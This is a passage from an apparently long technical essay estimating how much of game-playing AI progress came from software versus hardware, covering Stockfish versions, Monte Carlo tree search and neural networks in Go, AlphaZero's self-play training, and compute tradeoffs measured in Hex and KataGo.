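Progress since then has come in smaller steps. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, and Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 over version 16. Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, gained up to 20 over version 17. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, a figure that includes the gain from 17.1. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026 and is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

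An independent test also found a gain of about this size. The forum post *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni, 2025) reports 4,902 games between Stockfish 17 and a development version from two months before the release of Stockfish 18. The newer version rated 42 points higher, with a margin of error of 4. The developers' own tests showed gains of 45 points on one core and 40 on eight. Their previous round of tests had shown gains of only 32 and 29, so progress was uneven even over short periods.

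From version 16 to version 19, the gains add up to as much as 136 points in a little over three years, or about 43 a year, close to the 50 a year that hardware and software together produced in the older Swedish record. But the new figures are the best results from games between versions of the same program, and such games exaggerate improvements. Some of the gain also came from adapting the program to hardware, since the developers of version 18 rewrote parts of the code to use the instructions of modern processors.

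### Why "half" has no single meaning

Gains from hardware and software multiply. If a computer becomes 16 times as fast and a new program needs a sixteenth of the computing power, the combined effect equals running the old program on a computer 256 times as fast. Each factor contributes four of the eight doublings, so by that measure each accounts for half the gain. But removing either one would leave only a factor of 16 and lose about 94 percent of the increase, so by this second measure each is responsible for 94 percent.

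Counting in Elo points causes another problem, because the value of a faster computer depends on the program running on it. Consider four invented ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| New program | 2,500 | 3,000 |

The total gain is 1,000 points. If the old program moves to the new computer before anyone improves the software, hardware adds 300 points and software adds 700. If the software improves first, each adds 500. Hardware's share is therefore 30 or 50 percent depending on the order, even if every measurement is exact. On fast computers, hardware's share can instead be larger when the hardware changes first, as Kominek's curves show.

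Hardware's share of recent progress in Stockfish depends on whether progress is measured in rating points or in doublings of computing power. If hardware speed doubles every two years, it would double about 1.6 times between versions 16 and 19. At 73 to 99 points per doubling, that would add about 117 to 158 points, compared with up to 136 from software, so hardware's share is again about half. Its share is lower when measured in doublings. Versions 14 and 17 are also a little over three years apart, and matches suggest that version 14 needs 6 to 16 times as much computing time to keep up with version 17. The software improvement is then equal to 2.6 to 4 doublings, which would take five to eight years of hardware progress. Hardware's own 1.6 doublings in that period make up 28 to 38 percent of the total.

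## What new search methods were worth in Go

Go programmers changed their main method twice, whereas most leading chess programs kept alpha-beta search for decades and refined it. By 2008 all the leading Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), then two years old, and from late 2014 programmers began adding deep neural networks to it. Old and new programs competed during the same years, often on similar computers, which makes it easier to distinguish the gains due to each new method from those due to faster hardware.

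### Why alpha-beta search did poorly

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about 16 on average in Go and 6 in chess. A search of 31 million end positions reaches six plies in Go and more than eight in chess.

The lack of a good evaluation function was a bigger problem. Counting pieces works reasonably well in chess, but the equivalents are nearly useless in Go, where the effect of a move may not appear for another 50 or 100 moves (Gelly and Silver, 2011, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*). Programmers instead entered thousands of patterns by hand and often used alpha-beta search for local questions, such as whether a group of stones could escape capture.

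According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs used it to search deeper. This is an observer's judgment, not a measurement, but if it is right, those Go programs gained very few Elo points per doubling of processor power.

### Monte Carlo tree search step by step

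Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats four steps until its time runs out: selection, expansion, simulation and backup. The best-known version is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006.

In the selection step, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree it has stored so far. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of

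W/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that have tried the move, W is how many of them the side to move won, N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried, and a higher c makes it explore more.

Suppose the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three legal moves, and c is 0.5.

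| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Move C has the lowest win rate, but ten playouts are too few to estimate that rate reliably, so C gets a bonus large enough to give it the highest score. The program follows C and then chooses the opponent's reply in the same way, from the opponent's point of view. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

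The expansion step adds that position to the tree, the simulation step runs a playout from it, and the backup step updates the record of every position along the path. If the playout was a loss, C now has 4 wins from 11 and its score falls to 0.69, so the program tries A next. If it was a win, C's score rises to 0.78 and the program tries C again.

With enough playouts, UCT is certain to settle on the best move. Extra time lets the program search deeper and also judge positions better, whereas handwritten evaluation functions did not improve with extra time. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, programmers could once again benefit from Moore's Law.

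The quality of the playouts matters a great deal. MoGo, a French program, first looked for a way to save any of its stones that the last move had threatened to capture. If there were none, it looked for a move next to the last one that matched a simple pattern, then for a capture, and otherwise played at random. But a playout method that plays better on its own can make the whole program weaker. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues stress in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (2010) that both sides need to play about equally well in the playouts, so that the average result is still a fair guide to who is ahead.

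### The gain in handicap stones

After HandTalk won with 11 stones in 1997, the next Ing Cup prize was for winning with nine, and nobody ever claimed it. A list of matches on computer-go.info shows that three programs tried, in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and each lost all three of its games.

Even these handicaps overstate the old programs' strength, because people who knew their weaknesses could win while giving them many more stones. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, beat HandTalk after giving it at least 17 stones. Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones in 1998 and still won. MCTS programs were harder to exploit because their play is partly random.

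The table lists some of the later matches on the full board. All the opponents were professionals.

| Date | Program | Processor cores | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | 800 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 | Won |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 | Won |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 | Won |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 640 | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 | Won 1 of 4 |
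| August 2009 | MoGo | 640 | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 | Lost |
| August 2009 | Zen | 8 | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 | Lost |
| March 2012 | Zen | 22 | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 | Won both |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | not listed | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 | Won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | not listed | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | Lost |

The figure of 800 cores comes from *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), while computer-go.info lists 800 nodes of four cores each for MoGo in the first match. Either way, the supercomputer did not give MoGo an obvious advantage. If one professional grade is worth a third of a stone, the assumption used in computer-go.info's graphs, Crazy Stone's win in December 2008 was about two-thirds of a stone better than MoGo's result, on a hundredth of the cores. Single games are weak evidence, but these fit the earlier finding that MCTS programs gain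 much less from extra machines than from a faster machine.

Ranks on the KGS server are based on many more games. Before MCTS, the strongest programs there, such as Many Faces, were ranked about 6 kyu. MoGo reached 2 kyu in 2007, and by about 2011 Zen held 4 dan, a gain of nine ranks. Many Faces itself rose to 2 dan with a new version that combined its existing knowledge of Go with MCTS. Its rise helps show what the new search method was worth, because most of the change was in the search.

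Many Faces gained seven ranks, or about seven stones, in roughly five years. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it doubled two and a half times over those five. Each doubling is worth up to about one stone for an MCTS program, so faster chips account for at most two or three of the seven. That leaves four or more stones for the new method and improvements to it, although some of those stones may have come from using more cores.

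On the small 9×9 board the change was more abrupt. Gelly and Silver list approximate ratings from a server where programs play each other. The best traditional programs of 2006 were rated about 1,800 to 1,850, and a year later MoGo and Crazy Stone were rated about 2,500. Chips take two years to double in performance, so one year of hardware progress can explain very little of a jump of 650 points or more.

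A compute multiplier for the switch from traditional programs to MCTS would have to be based on how much traditional programs gained from each doubling of computing power, not on the 100 points typical of MCTS programs. If faster computers did almost nothing for traditional programs, the multiplier was enormous, and the gain is better measured in stones.

### Getting more from each playout

Researchers can compare MCTS programs with each other more exactly by holding the number of playouts fixed. Gelly and Silver did this with two improvements to MoGo on the 9×9 board.

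The first was rapid action value estimation (RAVE). In Go, a good move often stays good for some time, whatever happens elsewhere on the board. RAVE therefore evaluates a move using every playout in which the same player makes it, whether immediately or later. In one of Gelly and Silver's examples, Black lost both playouts that began with move *a* and won two of the three that began with move *b*. But Black won three of the five playouts that included *a* at any point, and only two of the five that included *b*, so RAVE rates *a* higher.

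These extra results arrive quickly but can mislead, because a nearby exchange may make a move pointless or urgent. MoGo therefore used a weighted average of the two win rates, giving RAVE a weight of

β = √(k / (3N + k))

where N is again the number of playouts through the position and k sets how long the program relies on RAVE. With k = 1,000, the weight is 0.99 after ten playouts, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 100,000.

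The second improvement was prior knowledge. When MoGo added a position to its tree, it gave each move an estimated win rate, as if it had already tried the move a number of times. The best estimates came from small patterns of stones whose values another program had learned by playing against itself. These estimates worked best when MoGo gave them the same weight as RAVE results from 50 playouts.

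Gelly and Silver played 2,300 games at each setting against GNU Go. The last column converts the win rates to Elo points.

| Version of MoGo | Playouts per move | Wins | Elo relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MCTS | 3,000 | 24% | −200 |
| With RAVE | 3,000 | 50 to 60% | 0 to +70 |
| With RAVE and prior knowledge | 3,000 | 69% | +139 |
| With RAVE and prior knowledge | 10,000 | 82% | +263 |

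Together the two changes gained 339 points with the same number of playouts. Gelly and Silver measured the gain from extra playouts only for the improved version. It gained 124 points when playouts increased from 3,000 to 10,000, which is 1.7 doublings, or 71 points per doubling. At that rate, basic MCTS would need 4.8 doublings, or about 27 times as many playouts, to match it.

That estimate could easily be several times too high. Dailey's scaling study found that MoGo gained 146 points per doubling against GNU Go over a wider range of speeds, which would reduce the multiplier to 5. If hardware speed doubles every two years, a factor of 5 to 27 equals five to ten years of hardware progress. MoGo's developers achieved that gain within about a year of the first MCTS programs.

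Some gains required almost no extra computing time. Gelly and Silver later replaced the formula for β with one designed to minimise the expected error of the combined estimate. This added 80 Elo points on the 9×9 board and more than 100 on the full board.

### Positions that more playouts did not fix

In some positions, a program with poor playouts may never catch up in practice. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs on two sets of 9×9 positions and increased the MCTS programs' playouts from 1,000 to 128,000, or seven doublings.

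One set contained 33 positions with a seki, in which two opposing groups share their last empty points and whoever plays there first loses their own stones. Neither side should play there, but a random playout eventually will. Zen and a program called Steenvreter, whose playouts contained a lot of Go knowledge, solved all 33 at their best settings. Fuego had no knowledge of seki in its playouts and failed in about half. More playouts usually helped only slightly, although one program, Aya, improved from 27 to 32. GNU Go, which relied mainly on handwritten knowledge, solved 29.

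In the other set of 15 positions, White was winning with two groups that any competent player could keep alive. In playouts, White sometimes lost one of them by accident. If White saves each group in 60 percent of playouts and the two fights are independent, White saves both in only 36 percent, so the program rates Black as ahead. Fuego had made this mistake in a real game in 2010, rating its chances at close to 50 percent for thirty moves after its professional opponent considered the game over.

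Huang and Müller counted a position as solved if the program put Black's chances of winning below a set limit. With the limit at 30 percent, Fuego solved none of the 15 positions, even with 128,000 playouts. Zen solved most of them. When they added stones to make one of the two groups completely safe, many programs did much better, because the search could then work out the one remaining fight.

In theory, UCT would eventually solve all these positions, so the compute multiplier is finite. But Huang and Müller cite a proof that, in the worst case, the time it needs can grow as a tower of exponentials (an exponential of an exponential, and so on). For a program like Fuego, a better playout rule could be worth more than any hardware anyone could build. But these positions were chosen to be difficult, so the test does not show how many games such mistakes decide.

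### How AlphaGo used neural networks

By 2015 the best MCTS programs had been beating top professionals for three years when given a four-stone handicap, but not when given three stones. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind described in January 2016, kept MCTS and added two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network estimates who is winning.

Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network. They then improved a copy of this network by having the copy play against earlier versions of itself. They used games that the stronger copy played against itself to train a value network to predict the winner.

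During selection, AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, and N and n are again the playouts through the position and through the move. UCT gives an untried move an infinite bonus, so a program that follows it strictly has to try all 250 or so legal moves before it can try any of them twice. In AlphaGo's formula, an untried move with a probability of 40 percent gets 40 times the bonus of one with 1 percent, and the program may never try most of the moves on the board.

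AlphaGo evaluates each new position by averaging the result of one fast playout with an estimate from its value network. A single value network estimate was nearly as accurate as averaging playouts in which the stronger policy network chose every move, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, five games to none without a handicap. It also won three of five informal games played at a faster speed. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

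### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed AlphaGo's parts one at a time and played the resulting versions against each other and against other programs. Each had five seconds per move on a machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
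| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone rated 1,929, Zen 1,888 and Pachi 1,298. Adding the policy network to a version with only playouts gained 959 points, and adding the value network instead gained 620. Adding both gained 1,433, close to the sum of the separate gains, so each network added strength that the other did not.

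The gain of 1,433 points overstates AlphaGo's advance over earlier programs because it is measured from the version that relied on playouts alone. AlphaGo's playouts contained less Go knowledge than its rivals' did, and this version won only 5 percent of its games against Crazy Stone. The full version's lead of 961 points over Crazy Stone is a fairer measure.

AlphaGo also played games in which it gave its rivals four stones, and won 77 percent against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi. Unlike in usual handicap games, AlphaGo kept the compensation points for moving second, so the four stones were worth three free moves instead of three and a half. The stones raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 200 per free move. At that rate, AlphaGo on a single machine was between four and five stones stronger than the best earlier program.

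### How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware

Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match with Lee Sedol began, that much of AlphaGo's lead might come from hardware. The largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and Zen used eight. With a single GPU, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181, which Brundage considered only slightly higher than its rivals' ratings. The comparison also left out the newest programs. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS that January, and Facebook's darkfmcts3 had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had probably made some progress at equal hardware, but that nobody could say how much.

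The full set of results for different numbers of graphics processors weakens this argument.

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was 252 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win about 81 percent of games. With two, it was 809 points ahead, which means winning about 99 percent. Going from two to 280 added only 430 more points. The one-processor version was probably so much weaker because both of AlphaGo's neural networks had to share the processor. Brundage's comparison therefore relies on an unusually weak version of AlphaGo, and two graphics processors were still modest hardware in 2016.

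Even the 252-point lead may be an underestimate. Silver and colleagues rated the versions in this table from games against each other at two seconds per move, while Crazy Stone's rating comes from games at five seconds. Games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the effect of hardware, so AlphaGo may have lost less than the 709 points in the table when it went from eight graphics processors to one.

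Tests of AlphaGo with parts removed are also evidence against the idea that hardware alone explains its strength. Without its networks, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, even though it ran on 50% more processors. But these tests don't compare methods on equal hardware either, because the full version used eight graphics processors and the version without networks used none. As in the argument between Hyatt and Dailey about chess, the answer depends on whether software that can use a new kind of processor counts as progress in software or in hardware.

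The policy network can also play without any search, which takes much less computation. Played this way, it won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran up to 400,000 playouts per move. The network needs about five milliseconds to evaluate a position, while Pachi had up to five seconds. This suggests that the network needed very roughly 1,000 times less time to play at Pachi's level, without allowing for the different processors or for three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors.

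Brundage also wrote, incorrectly, that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed all existing programs that used it. The network alone won only 8 percent of its games against Crazy Stone. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, claim more cautiously that the network could defeat state-of-the-art programs that build enormous search trees. The version improved by self-play did defeat Pachi, the strongest open-source program, in 85 percent of their games.

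Zen's results in 2016 show how well a Go program with neural networks could play without a huge cluster. In February, running on 20 cores, it beat an 8 dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. In July it beat a 9 dan with a two-stone handicap. An August version with no graphics processor and no value network lost to a 9 dan at the same handicap. Later that year, Zen used one machine with 44 cores and four graphics processors to win one of three even games against Cho Chikun, who had beaten Crazy Stone the year before while giving it three stones.

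If an MCTS program like Crazy Stone gains 50 to 100 points each time its computing power doubles, it would need 8 to 16 doublings, or 270 to 74,000 times the computing power, to close the 809-point lead that AlphaGo had with two graphics processors. At one doubling every two years, that would take 16 to 32 years. However, Brundage thought that AlphaGo's algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program on the hardware of ten or twenty years before.

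## When training compute is counted

AlphaGo's policy network matched Pachi in a few milliseconds per move, but only after three weeks of training. A comparison at equal thinking time leaves out that training, so it makes programs that do much of their computation before the game look more efficient than they are.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), or 45,000 TPU-hours. In its match against Stockfish, it used four TPUs for one minute per move. If all the chips were equally fast, training used as much computing as 675,000 moves at match speed, enough for about 11,000 games of 60 moves.

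Whether to count training compute depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants the strongest program for a laptop can mostly ignore it, because the network is already trained and the training compute per move shrinks with every game played. But it matters a great deal when estimating when programs could first have reached a given strength, because training must come before the first game. Older programs also required compute during development, including the test games behind Stockfish's handwritten rules.

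### How self-play turns search into network weights

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learns without human games, starting from random play and the rules. Its network outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss).

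Before each move of a training game, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations, guided by p and with v in place of playouts. The share of simulations that each move receives becomes a second set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero draws its move from π and plays both sides until the game ends with a result z. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

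The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 320 of its 800 simulations on it. The sacrifice then has a π of 40 percent, and training moves the network's probability from 5 percent towards 40. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a better estimate and can use its simulations to look further ahead. Over 44 million games of chess, the network learned to estimate in one evaluation much of what had previously taken a search of hundreds of simulations.

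AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training, which used 20,000 TPU-hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. This 875-fold difference does not measure how much computing power AlphaZero's method saved, because its large network needs far more arithmetic per position and the two programs ran on different kinds of chip. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte for its transposition table, which is little for a search of about 4 billion positions per move, so it probably played below full strength.

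### Exchanging training for thinking time

If training stores the results of search, more training should reduce the search a program needs during play. Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training replaces in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

Jones trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Every version played 1,024 games against each of the others for its board size. The networks and boards were small, so all the training took only about 500 hours of graphics processor time.

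On every board, the best agents played no better than random until training compute passed a threshold. Their strength then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. They gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or 150 per doubling. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 2,400 times as much as a 5×5 board. Jones could predict the results on larger boards fairly accurately from smaller ones.

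Jones summarised the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time (the fitted slope implies 70 percent). This is close to Kaufman's suggestion that doubling a chess program's speed might double its odds of winning, although in Jones's case the extra compute goes into training.

All these agents searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 node to 512 on the 9×9 board and fitted a formula for the combinations of training and test-time compute that give the same strength:

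log10(test) = −1.2 × log10(train) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

Training and test-time compute are both in arithmetic operations, with test-time compute counted per move. The Elo rating is relative to perfect play, so it is negative. For an agent 750 points below perfect play that used 10^15 operations in training, the right-hand side is −18 − 3 + 29 = 8, so the agent needs about 10^8 operations per move. With ten times as much training compute, the right-hand side falls to 6.8, or about 6.3 million operations per move. Ten times as much training therefore reduces the compute needed per move by a factor of about 16, which Jones rounds to 15.

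The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 operations and saves about 94 million per move, so it reduces total computation only after about 96 million moves. A developer preparing for a single tournament would do better to use the extra computation for longer searches during play. For a program that will run on millions of phones, the extra training is small relative to the computation it saves.

The exchange has limits, because no agent can search less than one node, and its rate changes with the level of play. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiments. At low levels of play, ten times the training compute replaced about 40 times the test-time compute, but at high levels, 40 times the training compute replaced only about 13 times the test-time compute. Near perfect play, larger networks alone were no longer enough,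 and training could no longer replace search.

A more recent experiment on a larger board suggests how much search a network can replace. *Hexbot Part 4* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes a network trained for 24 hours on 11×11 Hex. The programmer had it choose moves without any search and looked for the number of random playouts per move that plain MCTS would need to match it. For the best versions, that number was above 100 million, the top of the scale.

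The same programmer then trained a network about a sixth of the size on games from the larger one's self-play. It reached the same level of play about ten times as fast. Comparing the two networks at equal thinking time shows the small one's advantage but leaves out the large one's self-play, on which the small one depends. The large network may also simply not have trained for long enough, as the programmer suspects.

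### How large the network should be

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a small network on many games or a large one on few. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the best balance in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained AlphaZero-style agents with hidden layers 4 to 256 neurons wide and repeated each training run six times.

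They expressed the results in terms of playing strength, γ, where a player's Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ) and the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. With abundant training, strength grew with the number of network parameters N as

γ ∝ N^0.88

and, for networks of the best size at each level of training compute C, as

γ ∝ C^0.55

The exponents were almost the same in both games. The exponent for compute corresponds to about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but Jones had varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

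Setting the two expressions equal makes N^0.88 proportional to C^0.55, so the best network size N for a given amount of training compute C grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.63. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large, and the rest of the increase should go into longer training. Measurements of the best agents fitted this prediction well.

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go from self-play alone, both lie far below this line. If the line holds for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by using networks up to 100 times as large. The published training curves are consistent with this, because both programs improved little over long stretches near the end of training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best use of compute was to train a bigger network and stop well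 before improvement levelled off.

This is a long extrapolation, from simple networks on small games to a different kind of network on much larger games. It also covers only training, and a network that makes the best use of training compute can be too slow for a match. With a network 100 times as large, AlphaZero would have searched roughly 48,000 positions in a one-minute move instead of 4.8 million. When Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal test-time compute, larger networks did better only up to a certain size, which grew with the time allowed.

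In some games, larger networks can play worse even when thinking time is not the constraint. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that strength rose steadily with network size and then fell in checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds.

Their explanation depends on how often each position appears in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most common positions are openings, and the frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n. Networks learn the common positions best. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games also pass through the same simple endings. The largest Oware networks predicted these endings better than smaller networks did, but they predicted openings worse, and late in training they lost some of what they had learned about openings. Endings with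 few pieces are easy to search, so the improvement there was worth less than the loss in openings. The evidence is less clear in checkers. Games of chess and Go usually end with more pieces on the board, so AlphaZero may not have had this problem.

### The same strength from less training

A compute multiplier can also describe training, where it means how many times as much training compute the old method would need to produce an equally strong program.

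The step from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero is hard to express in this way. AlphaZero trained on Go for 34 hours and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40, a lead of 70 Elo points after less than half the training time. But the hours are not comparable, because the two programs trained on different hardware. Some of the changes also made learning harder. For example, AlphaGo Zero turned each Go position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, but AlphaZero did not use this method because it does not work in chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, treats AlphaZero's main achievement as being strong in three games with one general method.

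KataGo provides a much better measurement. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go. ELF trained on 2,000 V100 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 processor-years. It therefore used about a fiftieth of the compute, a gain equal to 5.6 doublings of hardware speed. At one doubling every two years, that gain would have taken about 11 years to come from hardware alone.

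Wu also estimated the saving from the number of times each program had run its network, adjusted for network size, and again got a factor of about 50. Wu had to estimate ELF's count from average game lengths, so it is approximate. The difference in strength is more certain. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo led ELF by 69 to 96 Elo points, both with equal searches and with equal time on the same processor. Wu estimated a saving of at least a factor of ten over Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers had trained over several years.

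To see where the gain came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one component missing each time.

| Component removed | What it does | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | Searches deeply on some turns and briefly on the others | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | Makes the search test unlikely moves, then drops the failures from the training data | 1.25 times |
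| Global pooling | Gives every part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds a second thing to learn from each position | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | Shows the network which part of the board decided the game | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones are easy to capture | 1.55 times |

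KataGo resolves a conflict in AlphaZero's training by searching more deeply on some turns than on others. The network learns best to predict results from many quick games, because each game yields only one result. But it learns best to choose moves from deep searches, which make games slow. By the end of its main run, KataGo searched up to 1,000 nodes on a quarter of its turns and 200 on the rest, and learned only from the turns with deep searches.

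The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. The four general methods contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on knowledge of Go contribute a factor of 2.6. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several components were still becoming more valuable when the two-day runs stopped. Differences in engineering probably explain some of the remaining gap.

Another likely cause is that KataGo began with a small network and replaced it with larger ones three times. By Wu's measure, evaluating a position with the last network took 24 times as much computation as with the first. If every evaluation had taken as much as with the last network, the same training would have lasted about 51 days instead of 19. This somewhat overstates the saving, because a large network would have learned more from the early games.

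According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo needed 513 processor-days (1.4 processor-years) of training to overtake ELF, but its later networks were trained for more than 15,000 processor-days. Their strength therefore comes from both a better method and about 30 times as much training. KataGo's methods also may not save as much compute in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that compute may need to be divided differently when the aim is to complete more long games of Go than when it is to search more chess positions.

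Gumbel AlphaZero, which Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, reduces training compute by changing the search. AlphaZero learns from the share of simulations each move receives. With 800 simulations, that share is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, but with 16 the search cannot try most of the moves on a Go board, and its results may be worse than the first guess.

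Gumbel AlphaZero instead picks a limited number of moves at random, favouring those that the network rates highly. The randomness comes from adding noise from a Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. It then tests these moves in rounds, dropping the worse half after each round until one is left. With 16 moves and 64 simulations, for example, each move gets one simulation, the best eight get two more each, the best four get four more each, and the best two get eight more each. If the value estimates are accurate, the resulting choice is on average at least as good as the network's own.

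The new method performed about as well as the old one in Go and chess when both used many simulations per move. It was much better with few, and a version of it could learn 9×9 Go with only two. Its compute multiplier therefore shrinks as the number of simulations grows, unlike that of alpha-beta search. The multiplier is close to one at hundreds of simulations but may have no finite value at a handful, because the old method hardly learns at all with so few.

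### Stockfish's small network

In 2017, Silver and colleagues wrote that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with those using faster, handwritten evaluation functions. Within three years, Stockfish had adopted a network that was fast enough to compete. Yu Nasu had developed the design, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), for shogi.

Most of an NNUE network's weights are in its first layer, which has tens of thousands of yes-or-no inputs. In the original design, each input stands for a combination of a piece, its square and a king's square. An ordinary move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's sums from the previous position instead of recalculating them. The remaining layers are tiny, and the whole network runs on an ordinary processor.

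The neural network roughly halved Stockfish's speed in nodes per second. Stockfish 12's lead of 174 Elo points over version 11 already includes this slowdown, because both versions had equal time. At the developers' figure of 131 points per doubling of computing time in ten-second games, the lead was worth 1.3 doublings. To match version 12, version 11 would need 2.5 times as much computing time and would search about 5 times as many nodes.

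Training the first networks took little compute, because they learned to predict the scores from Stockfish's own searches. For example, a processor core searching a million nodes per second would take 58 days to score a billion positions with searches of 5,000 nodes each. A 64-core server would take less than a day.

Later networks learned from positions produced by Leela Chess Zero, whose volunteers had run self-play on graphics processors for years. Recent versions of Stockfish benefit from this large amount of training done by another project, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count toward Stockfish. Christiano's choice of Stockfish 8 avoided this problem.

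### Grandmaster-level chess without search

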